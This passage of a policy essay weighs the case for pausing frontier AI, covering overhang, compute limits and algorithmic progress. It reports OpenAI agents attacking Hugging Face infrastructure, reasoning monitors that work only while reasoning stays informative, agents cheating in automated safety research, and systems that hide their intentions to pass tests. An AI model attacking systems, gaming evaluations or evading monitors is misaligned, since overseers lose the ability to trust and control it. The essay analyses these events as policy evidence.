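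A sceptic of a pause can cite the same report. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses for customers. In later tests, the standard ChatGPT setup cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The company also calculated that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. On this account, OpenAI already had most of the controls it needed but had failed to switch them on, and it could fix that without a pause.

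This is a serious reply, but it rests on OpenAI's own tests after the event, with monitoring as it stood in August. The outside investigators could not confirm that the safeguards were effective, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. Monitoring written reasoning also works only while that reasoning stays informative, a concern that led to the first threshold OpenAI proposed in November. METR had so much material to read that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data, so that they can find the causes of such behaviour.

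The incident therefore supports the claim that control lags behind capability, at least inside one leading company. It gives much weaker support to the claim about irreparable harm, because OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot", stopped the agents and reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

### What extra time would buy

Safety researchers may need the models that a pause would forbid. Nobody could have studied the behaviour seen in July in GPT-4, because GPT-4 was far too weak an agent to produce it. If the important failures appear only in models stronger than the pause allows, researchers will spend the pause studying the wrong systems.

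In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked whether AI agents could do some safety research. Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend. The team chose ten common alignment failures, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules.

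For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature and proposed training methods. They tried these on a small open-weight model with 2 to 7 billion parameters, in runs of about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests, and the agents used the scores to try again, for up to 48 hours. They could not have the small model imitate a stronger one. The program disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

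Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score each method covered:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. The team combined the shares from each test with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall.

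The agents improved on all ten failures. Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also raised scores on tests the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours proposing ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

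That comparison favors the agents. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and each automated result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The check on general abilities was also loose and could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, though none of these became a reported method.

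Chen and colleagues then gave a harder job to Claude Sonnet 5, a somewhat weaker model than Opus 4.8. It had to produce training data to correct an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap in simulated audits. The released Opus 4.8, with all its alignment training, reached 72%.

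Opponents of a pause can point out that capable models did this work. If every laboratory had stopped at GPT-4 in 2023, researchers would not have had these agents, and safety research would have been slower. If a weaker model can bring a stronger one close to release standard, perhaps each generation can help align the next while development continues.

Supporters can reply that the work needed only existing models. If developers stopped now, the same agents could keep improving systems that were no longer being replaced by stronger ones. The second experiment also covered a very small step in capability, since Sonnet 5 scores 156 on Epoch AI's index of general capability and Opus 4.8 scores 158. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because some failures may appear only when agents work for days and are expensive to reproduce. The Hugging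 Face incident was a failure of this kind, and a half-hour training run scored on a fixed test probably would not have revealed it.

Earlier in 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of human researchers was holding alignment back. If agents can now do some of that work, a month's pause would allow more safety research than it would have in 2023. The study therefore weakens the case for the pause requested in 2023 and strengthens the case for a later one, provided that the failures people most need to understand appear in models below the new pause's limit.

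A six-month pause might be useful but still much too short. Yudkowsky (2023) refused to sign the 2023 letter for this reason. He granted in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* that six months would be better than nothing, but thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Bengio signed the letter but partly agreed, saying in Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* that six months would not be enough "but we have to start somewhere".

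Yudkowsky objected to the length of the pause but not to the other premises. A thirty-year halt has far greater downsides than a six-month one, so it needs a much larger reduction in risk to justify it. He accepted those downsides because he thought that if anyone built superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone would most likely die. A reader who puts the risk at 2% could support the institute's pause but reject his.

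The philosopher Tamlyn Hunt doubted that any amount of time would be enough to make superintelligence safe. In Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, he argued that safety methods can only lower the probability of disaster, and that a superintelligent system would exploit any hole that remained. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, told him that nothing in the real world is perfect, but that some solutions are "good enough". A pause makes sense only if Leike is right, because if Hunt is right, it would never be safe to resume and the argument leads to a permanent ban.

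### Stopping alone

The DAIR statement, written by the researchers behind "Stochastic Parrots", rejected the idea that companies were caught in a race they could not leave. It described the race as a series of decisions driven by profit, which the companies could make differently. This view has some support, since OpenAI paused part of its training after the July incident without waiting for its rivals.

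However, OpenAI also expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. Suppose the leading company is four months ahead and stops for a year. Its closest rival catches up after four months, so the world gains four months at most, and the company that cared enough to stop then falls behind. The premise is therefore a little too strong, because a developer can pause alone for as long as its lead lasts, though it will rarely know exactly how long that is. A longer pause requires the others to stop too, either voluntarily or by law. The DAIR statement calls for regulation to shape what corporations do, so it is closer to the institute's position on the need for outside rules than it suggests.

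## The case against a pause

In the comparison (p − q) × H > C, opponents of a pause can argue that C, the harm done by pausing, is larger than supporters think, because a pause could forfeit benefits, protect established companies or never end. They can also argue that q, the probability of disaster after a pause, is no lower than p, the probability without one. A sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends, or a head start for careless developers, would raise q, perhaps above p.

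### Benefits that arrive late

Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a response to the 2023 letter, argues that a moratorium in the United States would delay progress in drug development, medical diagnosis, weather forecasting, education and legal services. This objection assumes that the benefits require models more powerful than the pause would allow. That was doubtful for education and legal services even in 2023, because the letter left GPT-4 on sale and most schools and law firms had barely tried it. A limit on general-purpose models would also not affect specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The objection is much stronger for benefits that only far more capable systems could bring, especially in medicine.

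The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to calculate what a delay would cost people who are alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, so a six-month delay to a technology that ended all those deaths would cost about 31 million lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, a launch increases life expectancy when:

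(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. But it compares launching now with never launching, and a pause only changes the date. Bostrom therefore adds safety research, which lowers the risk while people wait. The wait that maximises life expectancy is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. The yearly risk of death is m₀ before a launch (1/40) and m₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). If the term in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best not to wait.

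Suppose safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. If the initial risk is 10%, people should not wait at all. If it is 20%, they should wait about eight months, and if it is 50%, about nine years. The wait at 20% is short because each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during a year of waiting, while that year of safety research only lowers the risk from 20% to 18%.

These results depend heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the break-even risk in the first calculation would fall from 97% to 33%. The calculations also ignore everyone not yet born. Extinction would prevent those people from ever existing, so anyone who gives them weight will accept a much longer wait. In a note to an online version of the paper, Bostrom says that he left this analysis out and that finding the best date overall would require it. He also concedes that waiting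 50 years might make sense if people became confident that ordinary medicine was about to slow ageing dramatically.

Bostrom favours moving quickly until developers can build the system, then often pausing for months or a few years before full deployment so that researchers can study the real system rather than its weaker predecessors. His argument counts against stopping at GPT-4's level but supports a short pause much later. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström is unpersuaded and calls accelerating AI in present circumstances abhorrent. He is 58 and fears that the race towards superintelligence could kill him before he turns 65.

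### A jump when the pause ends

Overhang is unused potential, such as idle or newly built hardware, that accumulates during a pause and could cause a jump in AI capability when the pause ends. It is central to the case Belrose (2023) made in *AI pause will likely backfire*, part of a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who worry about AI risk write. She thinks nearly all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from abrupt gains in capability, because they leave no time to test one system and correct its faults before the next arrives. A pause that replaced several small steps with one large step would therefore increase the danger it was supposed to reduce.

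The size of the step is easy to calculate. If the compute available for the largest training run grows by a factor g each year, and the halt lasts T years, then:

jump = g^T

If available compute kept growing fivefold a year during a halt, the compute used to train a model could jump about 2.2 times when a six-month halt ended, 5 times after a one-year halt, and 25 times after a two-year halt. If better algorithms also halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, the jump after one year would be equivalent to 10 times.

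Developers have taken large steps before. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion fragments of text, which took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took more than 60 times as much, although OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in between. A step of 2.2 times is small by comparison, but 25 times is still large. Even after a two-year halt, the first new run would be no larger than one developers could have done by then without a pause. The danger comes from skipping the intermediate models, which would have given researchers and the public time to adjust.

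All of these figures assume that companies keep buying chips and building data centres at the old rate, even though they cannot use them for larger training runs. Belrose herself expects computation per dollar to double only every 2.5 years, which means growing by a factor of about 1.3 a year. The rest of a fivefold increase has to come mainly from higher spending.

| Length of halt | Compute still grows 5-fold a year | Growth slows to 2-fold a year | Spending stays flat and only chips improve |
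|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| One year | 5 times | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| Two years | 25 times | 4 times | 1.7 times |

The first column is probably close to correct for a six-month halt, because companies order chips and start building data centres long in advance, and they need chips to serve customers with existing models. They could move many of those chips to training as soon as the halt ended.

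A halt of several years is different, because investors fund much of this construction in the hope of better models. Brookings predicted that uncertainty about what would follow a moratorium would make it very hard for companies to plan hiring, research and products. Spending would probably slow, and the real jump would be well below 25 times. So the assumption becomes less believable as the halt gets longer and the predicted jump more alarming. A long halt with a fixed end date could be an exception, since companies would know when to have their hardware ready.

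There is little historical evidence either way. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for cases in which an important input kept improving while the technology that used it stood still. The land speed record comes close. Engines improved during the Second World War while record attempts stopped, and rapid gains began in 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. But the record did not quite return to its old trend before progress stopped again. A possible second case, which the study's author raised in a later discussion, is the US navy between the world wars, though most other great powers showed no such pattern.

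A regulator could avoid a jump by raising the limit gradually. If the limit rose fivefold each year after a one-year halt, development would run a year late. Belrose replies that politicians are unlikely to follow such a careful schedule, and that any attempt to catch up means faster growth than before. Returning to the old trend within a year would mean growing 25-fold in that year. The regulator would therefore have to keep controlling training for as long as companies had spare compute, which makes the pause last longer and gives opponents another reason to fear that it will never end. Limiting chip production would reduce the overhang at its source, but would be harder for a government to impose than a limit on training.

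### Who keeps going

Belrose assumed that any realistic pause would leave some countries out. She expected the researchers least concerned about safety to join laboratories in those countries. Illegal laboratories in the pausing countries, she thought, would rent hardware abroad. She also expected governments outside the pause to invest more while they had a chance to get ahead.

Brookings raised a similar problem within the United States. The government has too few people and too little technology to check every developer, so it would have to rely on companies and universities to certify their own compliance. Without a whistleblower, a false certificate would be almost impossible to detect, and dishonest developers would gain on the honest ones that stopped. Bostrom adds that a government might exempt its own national security work, which would move AI development into the military, where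 the public sees less and alignment work might be less competent.

If some developers pause, those who continue raise the risk of disaster only if they can catch up and are less careful than those who stop. It is not clear that they are less careful, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, one of the companies a pause would certainly bind. Cheating may also be harder than Brookings supposed. Brookings described computing power as readily accessible, but Sastry and colleagues argued that governments can detect the very large amounts that frontier training needs.

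The 2023 letter also called for a pause that included "all key actors", so its supporters can say this objection concerns a different proposal. But an opponent can reasonably ask what happens if some of those actors refuse. When a commenter defended a partial pause as a stop-gap until stronger international rules were in place, Belrose replied that supporters could not assume those rules would follow. She was right, because a country that pauses first bears the consequences even if no other country joins it.

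Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer alone relatively attractive, because it needs no new enforcement agency and ends automatically when the developer's lead runs out. But he estimates that the current lead is only a few months.

### Protection for companies already ahead

Opponents of AI regulation often allege regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves and keep competitors out. O'Callahan (2026), a programmer who signed the July letter, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that every signatory he knew was sincere. That is a good reply to an accusation about motives, but a rule can protect large companies even if none of its supporters wanted it to.

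A pause's effect on competition depends on how governments design it. If they forbade any training run larger than the leader's latest one, a challenger with a fifth of the leader's compute could keep growing, and would catch up within a year if its compute grew fivefold in that time. If governments instead required an expensive licence and audits for every large training run, established companies could afford them but a new company might not be able to. Opponents cannot argue that the same pause would both let weaker competitors catch up and keep them out.

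A pause could weaken competition between the companies it covers. Brookings found it ironic to put the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that protects competition, in charge of a moratorium under which companies would stop and restart together.

Narayanan, who had criticised the 2023 letter, made a broader objection in slides for a World Bank event. He argued that many proposed defences against superintelligence concentrate power in both companies and governments and make society less resilient. He also thinks that restricting AI to a few developers makes any shocks more sudden. He would rather strengthen institutions such as a free press and fair labour markets, which help a society withstand many kinds of failure.

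In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz accepts that deliberately slowing AI gives some group the power to steer it, and that this is a concern. He thinks the answer is to find the best way to arrange that power, because people may lose control of AI altogether if nobody steers it. Power could also become concentrated without a pause. Frontier companies already seem to use their best models internally for weeks or months before release, so faster progress would widen the gap between what they have and what everyone else can use. The risk of capture is therefore a serious reason to reject licences that only large companies can afford, but a weaker one to reject a simple limit on the largest training runs.

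### A halt that becomes permanent

Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, warned that a temporary pause could become indefinite. This could happen without anyone planning it. Brookings expected that, as a six-month moratorium neared its end, some people would want to extend it, others to lift it and others to replace it. If developers first had to prove their systems safe, they might never be able to, since a system that hides its intentions could pass every test. Governments would also become more reluctant to end the pause as the overhang grew.

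Bostrom also describes how officials could keep extending a pause even if none of them wants a permanent ban. They might always prefer to end it slightly later, just as a swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water may keep putting it off. Competition would normally force a decision, but a tightly enforced worldwide agreement would leave no competitor to do so.

Critics fear that a pause would lead to surveillance because training is getting cheaper. At Belrose's rate of hardware improvement, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $6 million in ten years and $400,000 in twenty. If better methods also halved the compute needed every year, the ten-year cost would be about $6,000. A government that wanted to keep the same abilities out of reach would have to watch a few companies at first and eventually a great many individuals. Belrose and Barnett both feared that enforcing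 this worldwide would require a global authority powerful enough to become a permanent tyranny.

This is a strong argument against a pause lasting decades. It is much weaker against one of six months or a year, when the largest runs would still need huge data centres. It also assumes that methods keep improving at the old rate, although money and researchers would probably leave a field with no prospect of using its results. And countries have restricted other technologies for decades without becoming police states. Construction of new nuclear plants in the United States, for example, almost stopped after the 1970s, partly because ordinary regulation made them expensive. AI might be harder to restrict, since software is easy to copy and researchers can work from anywhere.

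One compromise between a fixed end date and an open-ended safety test is a pause that expires unless legislators vote to renew it. Supporters of the pause would have to make the case for extending it, but legislators could still renew it every time.

### The Institute for Progress's alternative

In August 2026 Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that promotes faster scientific and industrial progress, assessed the case for pacing in *Should we pace AI self-improvement*. They identified three claims in the July employee letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, automation would be dangerous, and governments should therefore build the ability to slow it down.

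Fist and Khan largely accept that companies are moving rapidly towards automation. AI systems can complete longer and longer software tasks, and on one open problem in AI safety Anthropic's models outperformed two human researchers by 97% to 23% in a similar amount of time. They are less sure that automation will make AI improve faster. Shortages of compute or data could slow progress, and as of August Epoch AI's capability index showed no recent acceleration.

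They find it plausible that automation could help attackers design viruses before defenders can respond, let models improve faster than companies can monitor them, and give one company an extreme advantage. They say these risks are hard to evaluate with existing evidence. They consider the proposal to slow down too vague to accept or reject, because everything depends on how governments carry it out.

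Their version of pacing would begin only if automated research crossed a threshold for severe risk. The government would then encourage companies to move researchers and compute out of the dangerous work. Some would go to spreading the benefits of existing AI, including through specialised tools like AlphaFold, and some to making further automation safer, for example by improving control methods or using AI to repair flaws in widely used software. This answers much of the objection about lost benefits, since the chips and researchers would still be in use. It does not remove the overhang, because companies could return the same chips to frontier research as soon as the government lifted the limit. The plan would depend on better defences being ready by then.

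The approach might also appeal to people who disagree about where AI is heading. People who expect gradual progress can easily agree to a high threshold because they don't expect anyone to reach it, while people who expect an explosion of automated research get a rule that applies when it starts. Both sides would still have to agree on the threshold and on who measures it, and Fist and Khan have not yet proposed a threshold.

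Fist and Khan do think the United States should prepare now. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues looked for measures that would be worth having even if the risks turned out to be small. They ruled out any that would put cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that a few companies could use for their own benefit. They want companies to disclose more about automated research, and Congress to give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year. They also want investment in verification, because they fear that without it "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. Preparing now would also help after a serious incident, when Fist and Khan expect that a frightened public would demand action and that politicians without a plan might choose something crude, such as a ban on new data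 centres.

Fist and Khan want to extend America's lead over China to gain time for managing the risks, but this could conflict with their other goals. In October the Institute for Progress published a report on doubling that lead by the end of 2027. The United States could extend its lead by restricting China's access to chips, which would not require American laboratories to speed up. But if it did so by building more capable models sooner, it would bring closer the automated research that Fist and Khan want time to prepare for.

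## Whether many small research advances escape a pause

Both sides of the debate usually assume that stopping the largest training runs would largely stop AI from becoming more capable. Another objection denies this:

1. A model's capabilities are the combined result of many small methods and tools.
2. Universities and companies in many countries develop them.
3. Developing each one takes far less compute than any threshold a pause would use.
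4. A halt on giant training runs would therefore leave AI progress going.

A pause would gain some time if it slowed progress, though less than its supporters hope, and would achieve nothing if progress continued at its old speed. Working out which would happen requires figures for what new methods cost, how much they contribute and who develops them.

### What it costs to develop a method

Developing a new method usually takes very little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett studied Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight models whose developers had described their training in detail. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is not the Matthew Barnett of the 2023 debate. He listed 36 pretraining methods that developers had used in these models or their predecessors. For each method, he found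 the paper that introduced it and added up the compute for all the experiments the paper reported. Where he could, he also recorded the speed of the researchers' hardware.

One of the 36 is the Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all large language models. Its inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for all their reported experiments, roughly 1/500,000 of the outside estimate for GPT-4. They used a single machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100, an Nvidia chip that many laboratories later used for training. FlashAttention, from 2022, performs a central step of the Transformer with the same mathematical result but moves less data to and from the chip's memory. Developing it took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, on hardware equivalent to two or three H100s.

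Other methods need many chips, but only for a short time. ZeRO, which splits the data that training keeps in memory across many chips, took almost no computation to develop, but its inventors needed the equivalent of 50 H100s to test it. Nine of the 36 methods required a negligible number of operations.

Barnett then found that researchers could still have developed about half of the methods if a regulator had capped total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. About half would also have been possible under a hardware cap of eight H100s, which fit in one server. These caps are far tighter than anything in the pause proposals. The method in the catalogue that needed the most compute took 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, about one twenty-sixth of the 10²⁵ threshold that PauseAI and the EU use.

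The main weakness of these figures is that researchers rarely publish their failures. Barnett calls his totals a lower bound on the compute researchers used. If every success came with a hundred failures that each used as much compute, the Transformer would have taken about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is still tiny, but the most compute-intensive method would have passed 10²⁵. But each failure is a separate experiment, so failures would matter a great deal under a cap on a laboratory's total compute and hardly at all under a pause that limits individual training runs.

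Many of the papers also tested their methods only on small models, and confirming that they work on large ones can cost much more. But researchers with little compute would have found ways to use less, by running smaller experiments or stopping unpromising ones sooner. Barnett could not include methods that companies keep secret, and he left out post-training.

Research is becoming more expensive. Among methods that needed a significant amount of computation, the total required grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If this continues, the typical method of this kind will take 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, still a tenth of the EU's threshold. The claim that new methods fall below the threshold therefore seems likely to hold for some years, at least for pretraining.

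But Barnett counted methods without measuring how much each one contributes. His catalogue gives the Transformer the same weight as a program that splits text into fragments. Nine of the 36 methods mainly spread training over many chips, and further work of that kind would be much less useful if training runs could not grow.

### How much the small methods add up to

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the usual starting point for measuring how much small research advances contribute. Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on predicting standard collections of text. They fitted a formula in which each passing year has the same effect as making the model larger and giving it more data. The compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to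 14 months. Over the whole period, this comes to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency.

That formula gives the total without identifying the methods responsible. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify them by experiment. They began with ablations, in which they replaced the components of a small modern Transformer with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same prediction error.

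Most of the changes gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the separate results suggested a total gain of 21.7 times over the LSTM, the leading type of language model before the Transformer. When the team tested all the changes together, the gain was only 7.9 times, because the improvements partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text and models that use only some of their parameters at a time brought the total to about 76 times. That left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

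The explanation they propose is scale-dependent innovation, meaning a change of method whose benefit depends on how much compute the developer uses. To test this, they trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to each:

prediction error above the minimum = A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, and A and α are constants that differ between designs. A larger α means that extra compute reduces the error faster. The team found an α of 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage, meaning how many times more compute an LSTM needs for the same result, therefore grows roughly in proportion to:

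C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

Each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the advantage. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was about 77-fold for 2017 training runs and several hundredfold for 2023 runs. A Transformer with 2017 components had an α of 0.089, close to the modern version's, so later changes to the components do not seem to become more valuable with scale.

The second scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. The Kaplan scaling rule, published in 2020, favoured larger models, while the Chinchilla rule of 2022 increases model size and data equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the value of this change from the Chinchilla formula rather than by experiment, assuming that developers had followed each rule in turn.

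At 2023 levels of compute, they attribute a gain of 352 times to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, 3.7 times to the new rule and about 2.6 times to everything else. Multiplied together, these give about 3,360 times. Because the gains multiply, the team compared their logarithms:

ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) ≈ 88%

On this account, two changes produced 88% of the gain that could be reconstructed. The 22,000-fold gain the paper set out to explain is 6.5 times as large as the reconstructed total.

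These results are compatible with Barnett's. Inventing the Transformer took little compute, but most of its benefit came later, when developers used it in much larger training runs. A pause would therefore have prevented much of the benefit, though not the invention. A developer whose compute is fixed keeps the advantage that existing methods have at that scale, but it no longer grows.

The study's weakest part is its extrapolation. Its largest model had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3. Anson Ho, who co-led the 2024 study, criticised an earlier version in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* for "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". Over that range, a small error in α produces a very large error in the result. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two values of α by 25% in each direction, keeping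 the result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, their total ranged from 485 to about 35,900. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total. But researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

The study may also understate how much depends on scale. It treats mixture-of-experts, which uses only some parameters at a time, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies that estimate a gain of 7 or 20 times, growing with compute.

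Data is a bigger gap, because Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same text. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data explains most of what researchers call algorithmic progress, although he saw signs that changes to the algorithms were starting to matter more. Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They trained combinations of open model designs and open datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Over the six years, better data improved efficiency by a factor of 12 and better designs by a factor of 3.7.

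This partly restores the objection. Improving a dataset involves many small steps, such as removing duplicates and filtering out poor pages, and researchers can test these on small models, so no threshold would catch them. However, Patel and his co-author warn that careful filtering may help large models less than small ones, and that developers can improve the same web pages only so many times.

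Developers can also use an existing model to produce training data for a smaller one, a technique called distillation. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. During a pause, distillation would let more developers approach the best existing models, but it would not by itself take anyone past them, because the smaller model learns from one that already exists.

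The objection is strongest for post-training, which researchers have measured least. None of these experiments covers it, and it may have produced most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. Ho cites an estimate that puts the early gain from models that reason at length at about tenfold on some tests. Forethought suspects that this kind of training also depends on scale, because a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reward success, but it finds no conclusive evidence.

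### How quickly a fixed limit would weaken

Suppose a pause fixes the size of the largest training run while methods keep improving. Effective compute is the amount a developer would have needed, using the methods known when the pause began, to get the same result. If methods become a times more efficient each year, then:

effective compute after t years = limit × a^t

time for a tenfold gain = ln 10 / ln a

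A tenfold gain takes 2.1 years if a is 3 and 1.3 years if a is 6. After that gain, a developer restricted to 10²⁵ FLOP could train a model that would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP when the pause began.

Without a pause, training runs would grow as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts that growth at about fivefold a year for the models that use the most compute. If *a* is 3, effective compute would then grow 15-fold a year, and a tenfold gain would take about ten months instead of 2.1 years. A pause would cut the logarithmic growth rate to about 40% of its previous level, or to a little over half if *a* is 6. So even if the limit had no effect on research, progress would be much slower than before.

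The slowdown would be greater if methods depend on scale. Estimates of a come from years in which training runs kept growing, so they include gains that old methods produced only because developers used more compute. Forethought tried to remove those gains, using earlier, higher figures from Gundlach and colleagues. It estimated that efficiency doubled about every seven months with growing compute, but about every 13 months with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. At the slower rate, efficiency grows 1.9-fold a year, and a tenfold gain would take 3.6 years.

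Even 13 months may be too short an estimate of the doubling time during a future pause, because nearly all of that progress came from the switch to the Transformer. Without another change of that size, the doubling time would be much longer. But a pause would probably fix compute at around 10²⁵ FLOP or higher, at least ten million times Forethought's level, and nobody has measured how quickly methods improve when compute stays fixed there. Companies that could not train larger models might also move researchers and chips into improving their methods, which would increase *a*.

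Researchers don't agree on the value of a. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models across many tests, gives a central estimate of 6, rising to 9 for the models with the most efficient methods. Ho now guesses 10, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. He also lists an estimate of 20 by Aaron Scher. The estimates differ partly because the studies measure different things, and several include better data or some post-training.

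| Basis of the estimate | Gain per year (a) | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data*: small models, open designs and datasets | 1.57 | 5.1 years |
| Forethought: compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.9 | 3.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues: prediction of text, 2012–2023 | About 3 | 2.1 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*: results on many tests | 6 | 1.3 years |
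| Epoch AI: Ho's guess, including post-training | 10 | 1 year |

The high estimates have serious problems. Companies often do not disclose training compute, and tests become too easy before they can show a long trend. Many calculations also assume that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. Ho accepts Parker Whitfill's criticism that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than Ho's 2024 study found. The low estimates may understate growth, because they come from models too small to show gains that appear only at scale.

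The disagreement matters less for a short pause. Over six months, effective compute would grow by a factor of about 1.4 at Forethought's rate, 1.7 if a is 3, and 3.2 if a is 10. Over ten years, it would grow by a factor of about 600 at Forethought's rate and 59,000 if a is 3. A regulator could probably ignore research during a six-month pause, but over a decade it would have to lower the threshold repeatedly or restrict the research itself.

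Scale-dependence also makes the end of a pause more dangerous. If researchers discovered something like the Transformer during the pause, it might look only modestly useful at the permitted scale but become far more valuable once larger runs resumed. The jump in capability would then be larger than an estimate based on idle chips alone.

### Who would have to stop

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, industry produced more than 90% of the notable models released in 2025. This figure is weak evidence of who develops new methods, because a university can invent a method even if it cannot afford to train a notable model.

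Barnett's catalogue is better evidence on methods, and companies dominate there too. He attributes 29 of the 36 methods to industry and seven to universities. The university work includes FlashAttention and AdamW, a widely used procedure for adjusting a model's weights during training. Six of the seven took less than 10²¹ FLOP, so limits on compute would barely have affected them. The catalogue covers only published methods in two families of open models, so it leaves out private research at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which would probably increase the companies' share.

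The research is spread unevenly across countries. Researchers in the United States contributed to 24 of the 36 methods, and six came from China. The rest came from Britain, Canada, Germany and Singapore. Barnett thinks this count probably overstates China's share, because developers tend to cite their own work and DeepSeek had developed five of the 17 methods he found in its model. A broader measure suggests that China's role is growing. The United Nations University reports that the number of Chinese papers among the 100 most cited in AI rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024.

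The objection is right that no single country could stop the research, but universities around the world do not contribute equally to it. In a later paper, *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that relatively few people can advance the frontier, so restricting research would be more practical than the number of AI papers suggests. He thinks governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months. As methods improve, developers could train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor, and eventually perhaps on a single consumer graphics chip. Decentralised training would make this happen sooner.

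An agreement of this kind would prohibit restricted research, meaning work that advances frontier capability or weakens verification. Governments would have to track researchers as well as chips to enforce the ban, and Barnett accepts that this could be difficult. Forethought thinks a ban is less necessary than its supporters believe, because a firm limit on training runs would slow progress more than usually estimated. The two positions differ mainly over how soon governments would need restrictions. Even at Forethought's slower rate, a tenfold gain would arrive within four years, which is too soon for a halt meant to last decades.

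Restrictions on people would also be much less effective if AI systems took over the research. A pause on training normally lets companies keep running their existing models. Agents like those in Anthropic's study of automated safety research could use small training runs to search for methods that make models more capable as well as safer.

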